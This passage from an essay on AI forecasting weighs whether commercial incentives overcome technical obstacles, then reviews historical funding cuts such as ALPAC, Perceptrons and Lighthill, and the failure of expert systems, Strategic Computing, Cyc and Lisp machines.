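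The formula also gives a one in four chance that the next transformer-sized discovery takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one the size of deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander expects faster progress than this because the number of AI researchers has grown so much and AI systems will increasingly help them. He may be right, but his own list includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that the need for a new paradigm puts AGI safely far away, but it doesn't show that AGI is close.

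Alexander wrote that AI companies "won't risk" pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. If it stopped working, he would expect "a few months of confusion" while they tried proposals they already had, after which scaling would resume from where it had left off. Some readers took this as a broader claim about incentives. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten summed it up as AI companies all entering "hyper research mode" if scaling ran out.

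A few months seems plausible only if one of the existing proposals is good enough, and Alexander offers no evidence that one is. If none is, somebody has to discover a better one, and the relevant estimate is then his own median of nine or sixteen years. His stronger point is that a new method, once discovered, could be tested at full size much sooner than the transformer was. He says that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist.

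Companies also seem less focused on scaling alone than Alexander suggests. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. This supports the view that companies fund work on known obstacles. But some of the work Alexander expects after scaling fails is already under way, so a failure would lead to less new work than his account implies.

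### Conditions for the argument

Even a huge reward might not be enough to get a problem solved. People also have to recognise the obstacle and be able to measure success. Whoever solves the problem has to be able to profit from it, there have to be several possible approaches, and funding has to last until one of them works.

An obstacle can be hard to identify even when it is widely discussed. In the comments on *The Data Wall is Important*, one reader argued that money would run out before data. Under the usual recipe, developers increase a model's size in proportion to its training data, so the computing power they need grows with the square of the data. Training on the same text four times would therefore take sixteen times the computing power. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, only delayed the shortage.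 It required hard problems with answers that a program can grade, and he thinks those are now running short too.

A defender of the argument can reply that researchers don't have to agree on what the bottleneck is. LeCun is betting that models need to learn from the physical world. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to do without any human data. If one of them is wrong, the other isn't held back. This is a good reply to the objection that researchers disagree, but it doesn't address obstacles nobody has thought of.

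Measurement is a more serious difficulty because of Goodhart's law. Researchers may work to raise the score instead of solving the problem. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini illustrates a common criticism of language models with an image much like Dreyfus's monkey. Someone who wants to reach the moon builds ever taller towers, then switches to a hot-air balloon. A prize for altitude would have rewarded every step, even though neither towers nor balloons can reach the moon.

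Much of the recent progress in AI has come from tasks such as coding and mathematical proof, where a program can check the answer. Amodei said in 2026 that his one small, fundamental doubt about the long run was about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was nearly certain that developers would manage these too, because he already saw skills carrying over from tasks with checkable answers. Customers are another test, because they can stop paying for a model that scores well but does the job badly.

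But customers pay for what is useful to them, which might not be general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu to question whether current incentives will produce the kind of intelligence developers say they want. Acemoglu argues that markets can push innovation in the wrong direction, and that the AI industry favours automating work over helping people do it. If specialised products together earned nearly as much as a general one, companies would have little reason to remove the last obstacles to generality.

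An inventor's profits depend on how fast rivals can copy the invention. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner noted that the leading companies had since stopped publishing their most important methods, which should let an inventor keep more of the profit. But secrecy slows the field, because other groups have to rediscover what one has found, and several may waste years on an approach that a competitor has already tried and dropped. The transformer also shows that people can make an important discovery even if they don't collect most of the profit.

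Several routes may exist without attracting much money. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, complained in Fortune that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the single premise that more data and more chips would lead to AGI, which he had long thought unlikely to work (Marcus 2025). The alternatives have attracted much less. AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, have raised a little over $3 billion between them. That is probably around 1 percent of one year's private investment in AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares put at hundreds of billions of dollars. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with older symbolic methods, raised $13.5 million.

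Testing new ideas at a small scale usually takes few resources, so 1 percent may be enough to test many of them. There is also some evidence that interest shifts to new ideas when scaling disappoints. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a Reuters report from around the end of 2024 that major AI companies were seeing delays and disappointing results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that "everyone is looking for the next thing". The post points out that he had a motive to say so, because his new company had far less money for scaling than its competitors.

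Strong sales can also take resources away from basic research. Amodei said that an AI company has to order computing capacity well before it knows how many customers it will have. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and plans to split it evenly between customers and research. If customers need $70 billion worth, research gets only $30 billion. A defender of the incentives view can reply that the extra revenue will pay for more research later, and that companies will stop favoring the existing method once it no longer produces better products. That is probably true of the largest companies, but these changes take time, and the money must still be available when they happen.

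Aschenbrenner himself expected the rapid growth in spending to be temporary. He predicted that a single computing cluster would cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which he considered close to the most that big companies could afford. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at roughly 2 percent a year. If the rush of the 2020s didn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, AGI might be a long way off.

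Bottlenecks may also become harder to break. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites research suggesting that each unit of research effort has yielded less and less in many fields. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances about constant. Aschenbrenner expected the growth in researchers to slow once most of the best technical people already worked on AI. If he is right, AI systems would have to take over enough of the work to keep advances coming at the same rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the balance between AI's contribution and the rising effort that progress requires as the fundamental tension in forecasting.

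Funding could also stop for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the plausible conditions for another winter. Amodei said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing capacity for a boom that arrived a year late. One bankruptcy need not end the search for a solution, since competitors could hire the company's researchers, but a shock that hit all the companies at once might end it.

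### A strong claim and a weak one

The strongest form of the incentive argument is that any known obstacle will soon be overcome. This is true only if all the conditions hold for every obstacle, and for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view when they write about data, though they allow that progress could hit some kind of wall. Aschenbrenner and Amodei don't go as far, since each expects a solution but sees a real chance of failure.

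Problems that have stayed open for a long time are the obvious evidence against the strong form of this view. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another EA Forum post, gives the example of hierarchical planning, in which making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat. The post claims that language models have made no progress on this or the other problems it lists, and that nobody can predict how long basic science will take. The first claim looks too strong, because Transformer reports that the best models are improving at breaking goals into steps, although they often fail on long tasks. The second is harder to dismiss, because a reward can increase the number of people looking for an idea without making it possible to predict when they will find it.

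The weak form of this view is only that a named obstacle is poor evidence of a long stall. It is much easier to defend than the strong form, and it barely depends on incentives. Critics have named obstacles throughout the history of AI, including just before some of its largest advances. Suppose a forecaster gives a long stall a 20 percent chance, and critics would be pointing to a serious obstacle with 95 percent probability if a stall were coming and 90 percent if it weren't. After hearing from the critics, the forecaster should raise the chance of a stall only to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90), or about 21 percent.

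The forecaster's estimate has hardly changed, but the same would be true for someone who had started at 70 percent. The weak form gives neither of them a reason to think a stall unlikely. It also doesn't cover better evidence, such as a proof that no method of a certain kind can work, or repeated failures by well-funded groups that tried different approaches. If such evidence appeared in half of the cases where a stall was coming and in a tenth of the others, the first forecaster's estimate should rise from 20 percent to about 56 percent.

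## Why AI funding was cut between 1966 and 1974

People who expect a technical obstacle to cause an AI winter usually point to three early episodes: the American cuts to machine translation after 1966, the decline of neural networks after 1969, and the British cuts after the Lighthill report of 1973. Researchers had run into a real problem in all three, but it is harder to establish that the problem caused the loss of funding, because funders had other reasons too. An obstacle was sufficient for a cut if funders would have made the cut whatever else was true. It was necessary if funders would have kept paying had researchers overcome it. It was only an occasion for the cut if funders had already decided to make it and wanted an argument.

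### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The US government paid for machine translation largely because it wanted to read Soviet science. *The present status of automatic translation of languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) cites an estimate that about 150 Americans worked on it in 1958, at a cost of around $1.5 million. *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971) reports that by 1962 there were twelve research groups in the United States and 48 worldwide.

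Much of the early optimism about machine translation came from a public demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University in 1954. Josselson, who worked in the field himself, later pointed out that researchers had tailored the glossaries and grammars in the first experiments to the few texts the computer would translate, so success was guaranteed. Many people in the field concluded that they needed only a bigger dictionary and more grammar.

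Machine translation programs needed a way to choose between the meanings of a word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the classic example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to his survey. He imagined a story in which a boy called John finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens are, and the neighbouring words don't contain that information.

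Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need a universal encyclopedia to make such choices, and he considered the idea of giving it one absurd. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people constantly infer facts that nobody has written down. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might begin with tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain, and the job looks almost finished. But he thought the last few words would take many times as much effort as all the others. He recommended that projects use a human editor instead of waiting for full automation.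 Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) described a growing minority who thought the field had reached an impasse that only a radical change of approach could end.

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for most of the American work on machine translation. In 1963 they asked for outside advice, and the following spring the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) put federal spending over roughly a decade at $19.8 million. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, thinks the real figure was nearer $12 million or $13 million, because much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment (*ALPAC*, 1996). He adds that two of the committee's members had worked on machine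 translation and become disillusioned with it.

One member, the psychologist John Carroll, asked 18 students who knew no Russian to rate translated sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale, without telling them which ones came from a machine. Three human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, while three machine translations averaged 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea after considerable study. In a separate test with physics texts, comprehension was 29 percent lower with raw machine output than with human translation, and still 13 percent lower after an editor had corrected the output.

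Ambiguity caused many of the errors, but not all. IBM researchers counted the corrections that editors made to four machine-translated articles, and in three of them multiple meanings were the most common reason for a correction. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little examined a larger sample of 7,573 corrections and found that missing words were the biggest group, at 35 percent. More than half of the missing words were articles such as "the", which Russian doesn't have.

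The committee also compared costs. Its table assumes an agency with 50 analysts who need 11 million Russian words translated in a year:

| Method | Quality | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation with human correction | Fair | $400,000 |
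| Machine translation without correction | Unsatisfactory | a little over $80,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. It charged $21.60 per thousand Russian words. Corrected machine translation cost $36, about two thirds more, but that was still less than the agency's own translators cost. Hutchins (2014), in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, summarises the committee as finding machines twice as expensive as people, which is too high by the committee's own figures. The machine price is more than twice the service's price of $16 per thousand words, but that price is for English words, not Russian ones. Machine translation was also slow. The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document,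 mainly because of queues, editing and production, while the service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The committee argued that the extra time needed to read uncorrected output reduced the saving shown in the table. Uncorrected output cost $7.63 per thousand Russian words, $13.97 less than the service, but took an extra 0.08 hours to read. An analyst's hour cost $10, so each reader used up 80 cents of the saving, and 18 readers were enough to eliminate it. The committee noted that one agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations.

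This calculation probably undervalues raw machine output. Many people who receive a copy of a document never read it, and some only want to know whether it is worth translating properly. With a single reader, raw output would have saved $13.17 of the $21.60. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, reports that scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, chose machine translation when they had a choice.

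The most important reason may have been that the committee saw hardly any need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service's Washington office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to mechanise a small and already depressed trade. It admitted that "our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need".

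Some of those involved feared that people would misread the committee's report as a call to end research on language, so Pierce added a statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year, even by the committee's own high estimate. But Pierce wanted the money to go to basic science, and the committee saw no prospect that machine translation would soon be useful.

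According to Troike, the American government eliminated virtually all its support, and Hutchins writes that substantial funding did not return for about twenty years. But the decline had begun before the report came out. Hutchins notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown's had received no funding after 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $2.05 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in *Science*, already described the remaining American projects as few. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

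Machine translation became useful long before any system could handle Bar-Hillel's sentence. In 1970, four years after the report, the Air Force began using a system called Systran. The European Commission adopted it in 1976, and a Canadian system, Météo, started translating weather reports the same year. Meanwhile, Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. Around 1990, a group at IBM published results from a system based purely on statistics from large collections of text, much like the approach Jelinek's group had taken to speech. By 2014, statistical methods dominated research. Large language models, which learn from far more text, now generally identify the correct meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence.

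Ambiguity was probably a necessary reason for the cut, but not a sufficient one. If unedited machine translation had been as clear as human translation, it would have cost about a third as much as the cheapest human service, and the committee's economic argument would have failed. But Bar-Hillel explained the problem in 1960, and the Air Force still spent more in 1964 than in any other year the committee listed. The other cause was weak demand. Research continued in Canada, France and Germany, where ambiguity was just as hard a problem, and funding later grew in places that had to publish or trade in several languages. This comparison is imperfect because the report also discouraged funders abroad.

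The case supports the claim that funders leave when researchers get stuck, but it is a poor test of what a large reward can do, because the possible reward was small. The committee estimated that all spending on translation in the United States, public and private, was about $22 million a year, and even a complete solution would have captured only part of that. Troike thought the committee's verdict was too harsh, but he still called the cut timely because the existing projects had used up most of what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. If he was right, more money for the same projects would probably have achieved little.

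### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert's proof about XOR applies only to a single layer of units, and a simple two-layer network can compute XOR. In one such network, unit A fires when the two inputs add up to more than 0.5, unit B fires when they add up to more than 1.5, and the output unit fires when A − B exceeds 0.5.

A person chose those numbers, but a useful network has to find its own from examples. Researchers could train a single unit by comparing its answer with the right one and adjusting the weights, but nobody supplies right answers for A and B. A threshold unit also gives very little feedback because it is either on or off. If A's input rises from 0.30 to 0.31 while its threshold is 0.5, A stays off and the network's error doesn't change, so the researcher can't tell whether the adjustment was in the right direction.

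Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly with their input. A logistic unit in A's position would raise its output from about 0.450 to 0.453. That change slightly affects the final answer, so calculus can show how much each weight contributed to the error. Paul Werbos described the essential procedure in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only after the 1986 *Nature* paper. During those twelve years, the field lacked people looking for a training method at least as much as it lacked the method.

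Neural networks were already at a disadvantage when *Perceptrons* appeared, although the book is usually blamed for the loss of funding. The main evidence for blaming it is the order of events. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, worked in a laboratory funded by the US Navy. The big sponsor of AI in the 1960s was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the forerunner of DARPA. Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM article on the 1970s that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, where Minsky and John McCarthy had founded the leading AI laboratories. Both men preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. ARPA's spending already reflected this preference before *Perceptrons* was published, so the book cannot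 explain it.

The lack of a method for training multilayer networks was a much better reason to abandon neural networks than the XOR proof, which does not apply to networks with a second layer. It may also have been a necessary one, because sponsors would hardly have ignored networks that could learn to recognise photographs. The book seems less to have caused the shift than to have given people who already favoured symbolic AI a rigorous argument for their choice.

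### The Lighthill report and the combinatorial explosion

Symbolic AI had its own obstacle. Many of its programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows explosively with their length. Suppose a program has ten options at every step and can check a million sequences per second:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
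| 5 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | nearly 3 hours |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Discarding bad options helps far more. If the program could reliably discard seven of the ten options at every step, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of twenty steps, which it could check in an hour. But it needs rules for choosing which seven to discard, and rules that work for one kind of problem often fail for another.

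In the early 1970s computer scientists developed a theory of which problems are hard in this sense. According to Haigh, they found that the key problems in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing seemed to be NP-complete or worse. This made it unlikely that a single method would remove the difficulty in all these areas.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion a central criticism in his 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. But according to Haigh, the council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre for AI research. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

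The historian Jon Agar, whose analysis Haigh draws on, argues that AI researchers had made themselves vulnerable to this kind of attack when they won support by presenting narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence. A critic who denied the connection could accept all their results and still reject the programme. Mitchell makes much the same complaint about narrow successes, but Lighthill was advising people who controlled a budget.

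At Edinburgh, the combinatorial explosion looks like a justification for the cut rather than its cause, since the council seems to have wanted the cut before Lighthill wrote his report. But disappointing results may have been among the council's reasons for wanting it. If so, the combinatorial explosion influenced the decision earlier and less directly than the usual account suggests.

In the usual story, the Lighthill report also destroyed support for AI throughout Britain and led funders elsewhere to scrutinize the field more closely. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory set off an international collapse, or how it could have. The timing doesn't show that it did, because American science funding was changing at the same time for reasons unrelated to Lighthill.

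Nobody has found a way to do exhaustive search with little computation, so programmers dealt with the combinatorial explosion one problem at a time, using faster machines and better rules for discarding options. IBM's Deep Blue did this for chess in 1997, examining about 200 million positions a second.

### Congress and the military budget

For most of the 1960s, ARPA funded favoured AI laboratories without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, came from a military contractor and had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money, returned to its faculty, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. Such funding suited researchers with long-term goals very well, but it depended on the goodwill of a few officials.

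During the Vietnam War, many people feared that the armed forces had too much influence over university research, and Congress barred ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. Histories of AI usually call this restriction the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. Haigh dates the law to 1973, whereas other accounts date the original amendment to 1969, four years before Lighthill's report. The amendment's supporters were worried about the Pentagon's influence, not AI's technical problems. ARPA became DARPA, adding "Defense" to its name, and attached more conditions to its grants, while responsibility for basic research moved towards the National Science Foundation.

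Technical obstacles in AI were neither necessary nor sufficient for this change in the law, which applied to ARPA's research whether or not a field was making progress. But AI was badly placed to cope because it depended heavily on government agencies. Haigh gives three reasons for this dependence: a few laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced little that a company might want to sell. The third reason is partly a technical failing. ARPA had also supported computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and both had obvious commercial uses. AI researchers had fewer other sources of funding when their main sponsor became stricter. The field's unsolved problems therefore probably made the law's effects worse.

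Results did matter in DARPA's decision to cut back its work on speech. The cut followed the agency's speech-understanding programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, and an audience member recalled the episode at the 1984 panel. The cut probably wouldn't have happened without disappointment in the programme, but that doesn't mean speech recognition had reached a dead end. IBM was funding Jelinek's group to work on it in the same years, and the group eventually succeeded.

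### What remains of the first winter

All of these cuts affected particular places and projects. Haigh looks at the rest of the field and argues that there was no general winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group. It grew by about 19 percent a year from 1969 to 1973, roughly doubling, and by about 23 percent a year from 1973 to mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the winter. By then, one in eleven members of the Association for Computing Machinery belonged to the group.

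Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. By one historian's count, ten pioneers attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, and nearly a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In 1979 American researchers founded a national association. Haigh also searched Google's database of English-language books for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found that its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which histories describe as a golden age, then rose steadily through the 1970s. The book search is weak evidence about research, since it also counts books that attacked AI and novels about it.

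Haigh plausibly explains where the bleaker version of events came from. The researchers who lost the most worked at a few famous laboratories, and they and their students later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The podcast network TWiT, summarizing an interview with him, describes what those laboratories went through as a funding "frost".

American machine translation did lose nearly all its government support, Michie's laboratory lost its backing, and DARPA's favourite laboratories had to accept closer supervision. But his figures undermine the idea that AI as a whole stalled for technical reasons in the early 1970s and that people then gave up on it.

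Machine translation is therefore the only fairly good precedent from this period for a technical obstacle causing a winter, and it was a single application with a small market. In all these cases, public officials made most of the important decisions. They had budgets and critics to consider but did not stand to get rich if the research succeeded, unlike the companies and private investors who put their own money into AI in the 1980s.

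## Why expert systems failed despite commercial money

By 1985 companies and private investors were putting about a billion dollars a year into AI, mostly because of expert systems. To build one, somebody had to extract a specialist's knowledge and write it down as rules, which was slow and expensive. This problem was well known, and researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Anyone who removed it could expect to earn a lot, and several governments were also funding work on it. Investors and governments withdrew their money before anyone had succeeded. Of all the episodes in the history of AI, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that strong incentives get known problems solved.

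### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which is a collection of facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a particular case. As an invented example, a program that checks orders for computers might contain these two rules:

- IF the order has more than four disk drives AND the cabinet has one power supply, THEN add a second power supply.
- IF the cabinet has two power supplies AND its slots are full, THEN add an expansion cabinet.

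Suppose a customer orders six drives, which fill every slot. The order meets both conditions of the first rule, so the engine adds a power supply. The second rule now applies, so the engine adds a cabinet. This reasoning from facts to their consequences is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, finds the rules that would establish it, and checks whether the patient meets their conditions.

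John McDermott, one of the 1984 panellists, designed a system called XCON to check orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made minicomputers. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom.

Much of the approach came from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how his team interviewed leading chemists in the 1960s and turned their methods into rules for identifying molecules. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depended more on how much good knowledge it contained than on how cleverly it reasoned. His group later helped build MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. They then removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the engine that applied them, creating a "shell"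 that others could fill with rules from other fields.

### Why rules were expensive to write and maintain

A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

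Even a few hundred rules took a long time to write. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN's developers took twenty person-years to write 475 rules, or about 24 per person-year. At that rate, a system with 30,000 rules, which the US military wanted by the early 1990s, would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Developers also had to redo most of the work for each new subject.

Expert systems were brittle as well. Suppose a manufacturer brings out a disk drive that needs almost no electricity. The first rule above would still add a second power supply, because the rule counts drives and the program contains nothing about what a power supply is for. An engineer can add an exception, but has to check that it doesn't interfere with the other rules. Most pairs of rules never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do among about 115,000 pairs in a program with 480 rules, or about 450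 million in one with 30,000.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Assuming, for illustration, that each cost $100,000 a year, maintenance came to $5.9 million, far less than the savings if the systems really saved $40 million a year. But some accounts give $40 million as XCON's total savings over six years, or about $6.7 million a year, in which case maintenance would have used up most of the benefit. DEC was also unusually well placed to use expert systems, since it faced the same kind of problem with every order. Haigh argues that software for automating expertise ended up requiring companies to hire new experts, whom most could not find or afford.

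Some expert systems would have disappointed their buyers even if their rules had cost nothing to write. Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research* that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little time. Several people may handle an airline reservation over several days, so the airline mainly needs a good database and has little use for a stand-alone expert system.

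### Private attempts to remove the bottleneck

IBM, General Electric, General Motors and Texas Instruments built expert systems for their own use. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system start-up, recalled that a new start-up seemed to appear every week. In *21st-Century AI*, Menzies (2003) compares the excitement to the dot-com boom.

Many of the start-ups sold shells, which were expert systems without the knowledge. Senator explains that this was a poor business because acquiring and writing down the knowledge was the main cost of an expert system, and a customer who bought a shell still had to pay for that work. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their industry.

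Researchers did work directly on knowledge acquisition, the expensive part. Senator counts four papers on it at the main American AI conference in 1986, the first year the term appeared there. The following year the organisers grouped the subject with machine learning, perhaps because they saw that writing rules by hand would not be enough. Around 1990 many researchers turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program stores past problems with their solutions and retrieves the most similar one. These programs often retrieved an old solution without adapting it to the new problem.

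The boom may even have slowed the search for a better method. Roland and Shiman describe companies luring bright students out of graduate school with $30,000 salaries. Those students left to build expert systems, but some might otherwise have researched what expert systems lacked.

Expert systems also never became a very large business, but they attracted undue attention, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a retrospective by a writer who dealt closely with AI vendors in the 1980s.

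### Strategic Computing

The US government's main effort was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, converts this to about $2.7 billion in today's money. DARPA planned to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together and combine them in machines that could see, hear, speak and think. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the initiative's three applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

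All of these applications needed expert systems, so DARPA wanted a powerful shell that its contractors could fill with whatever knowledge a project required. Existing systems had around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second. Saul Amarel, who ran the agency's computing office in the middle of the decade, thought that a "generic expert system" was a contradiction in terms, since nobody is an expert in everything.

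Most of the money did not go towards the bottleneck. DARPA's managers believed that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back, and they paid for much faster computers. A faster computer applies rules more quickly but doesn't help anyone write them. DARPA hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the new shells. By Roland and Shiman's figures, the companies' contracts and extensions add up to about $11 million, roughly 1 percent of the programme's budget. DARPA also paid the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman to work specifically on knowledge acquisition.

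More money might not have helped much. DARPA's annual spending on AI rose from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer saw a risk that there would be more money than scientists. Teknowledge had almost no products when it won its contract, and IntelliCorp had until recently been a genetic-engineering software firm. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that these were the best proposals DARPA received.

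In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office. He had already argued in print that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, and that AI researchers had found no general principles behind them. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, recalled that Schwartz gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Schwartz let the existing contracts continue but told IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to expect no more support for their shells. Teknowledge's shell arrived late and fell short of what the company had promised.

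By the end of 1987 DARPA had also abandoned its main driverless-vehicle project, and its leaders later turned to high-performance computing for science. The faster computers did arrive, but *ARPA and SCI* argues that nobody could do much with an expert system on them. It quotes Roland and Shiman's conclusion that building a generic expert system was impossible with the knowledge of the time. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, wrote that the field still had no theory of how to make rule-based systems larger without making them incomprehensible.

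The programme had some successes. Its work on speech recognition went well, and DARPA later held contests that helped start the modern driverless-car industry. A planning system called DART scheduled military transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman report that DART saved the Defense Department more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the savings may partly reflect how inefficient military planning had been. Still, a programme can evidently pay for itself without removing the obstacle that defeated its main goal.

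### Japan, Britain and Cyc

Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped prompt Strategic Computing, because Feigenbaum and others warned that Japan might overtake the United States in computing. The Japanese government wanted computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and it paid for parallel machines designed to run logical inference very fast. It spent over ¥50 billion between 1982 and 1992, about $400 million at the exchange rates of the time. The project's engineers built working parallel machines, but not ones that could hold a conversation. According to *ARPA and SCI*, most Western evaluations judged the project a failure, or at least not a very productive investment.

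Britain answered Japan with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 with £350 million. Alvey covered chips and software engineering as well as knowledge-based systems. It revived British AI research ten years after the Lighthill report, but the government did not fund a second phase.

The most direct attempt to remove the bottleneck was Cyc, which Doug Lenat, a former Stanford professor, began at an American industrial consortium in the 1980s. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, so he planned for his team to write down everyday knowledge by hand until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that the first stage would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that the consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but those figures may be for the whole consortium, which had other projects.

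Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and now has about 30 million rules, over 60,000 times as many as the first version of XCON. Lenat's plan still didn't work, partly because nobody could keep so much knowledge consistent in one system. This is good evidence that expert systems needed something other than more rules.

### The collapse of the Lisp-machine market

Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Xerox and Texas Instruments made them too.

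Sun Microsystems and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers. They had many more customers than the makers of specialised Lisp machines, so they could spread the cost of each new design over more computers and improve them faster. By 1987 some of these workstations ran Lisp about as well as Lisp machines and cost much less. The Lisp machine market, worth around half a billion dollars, disappeared in about a year.

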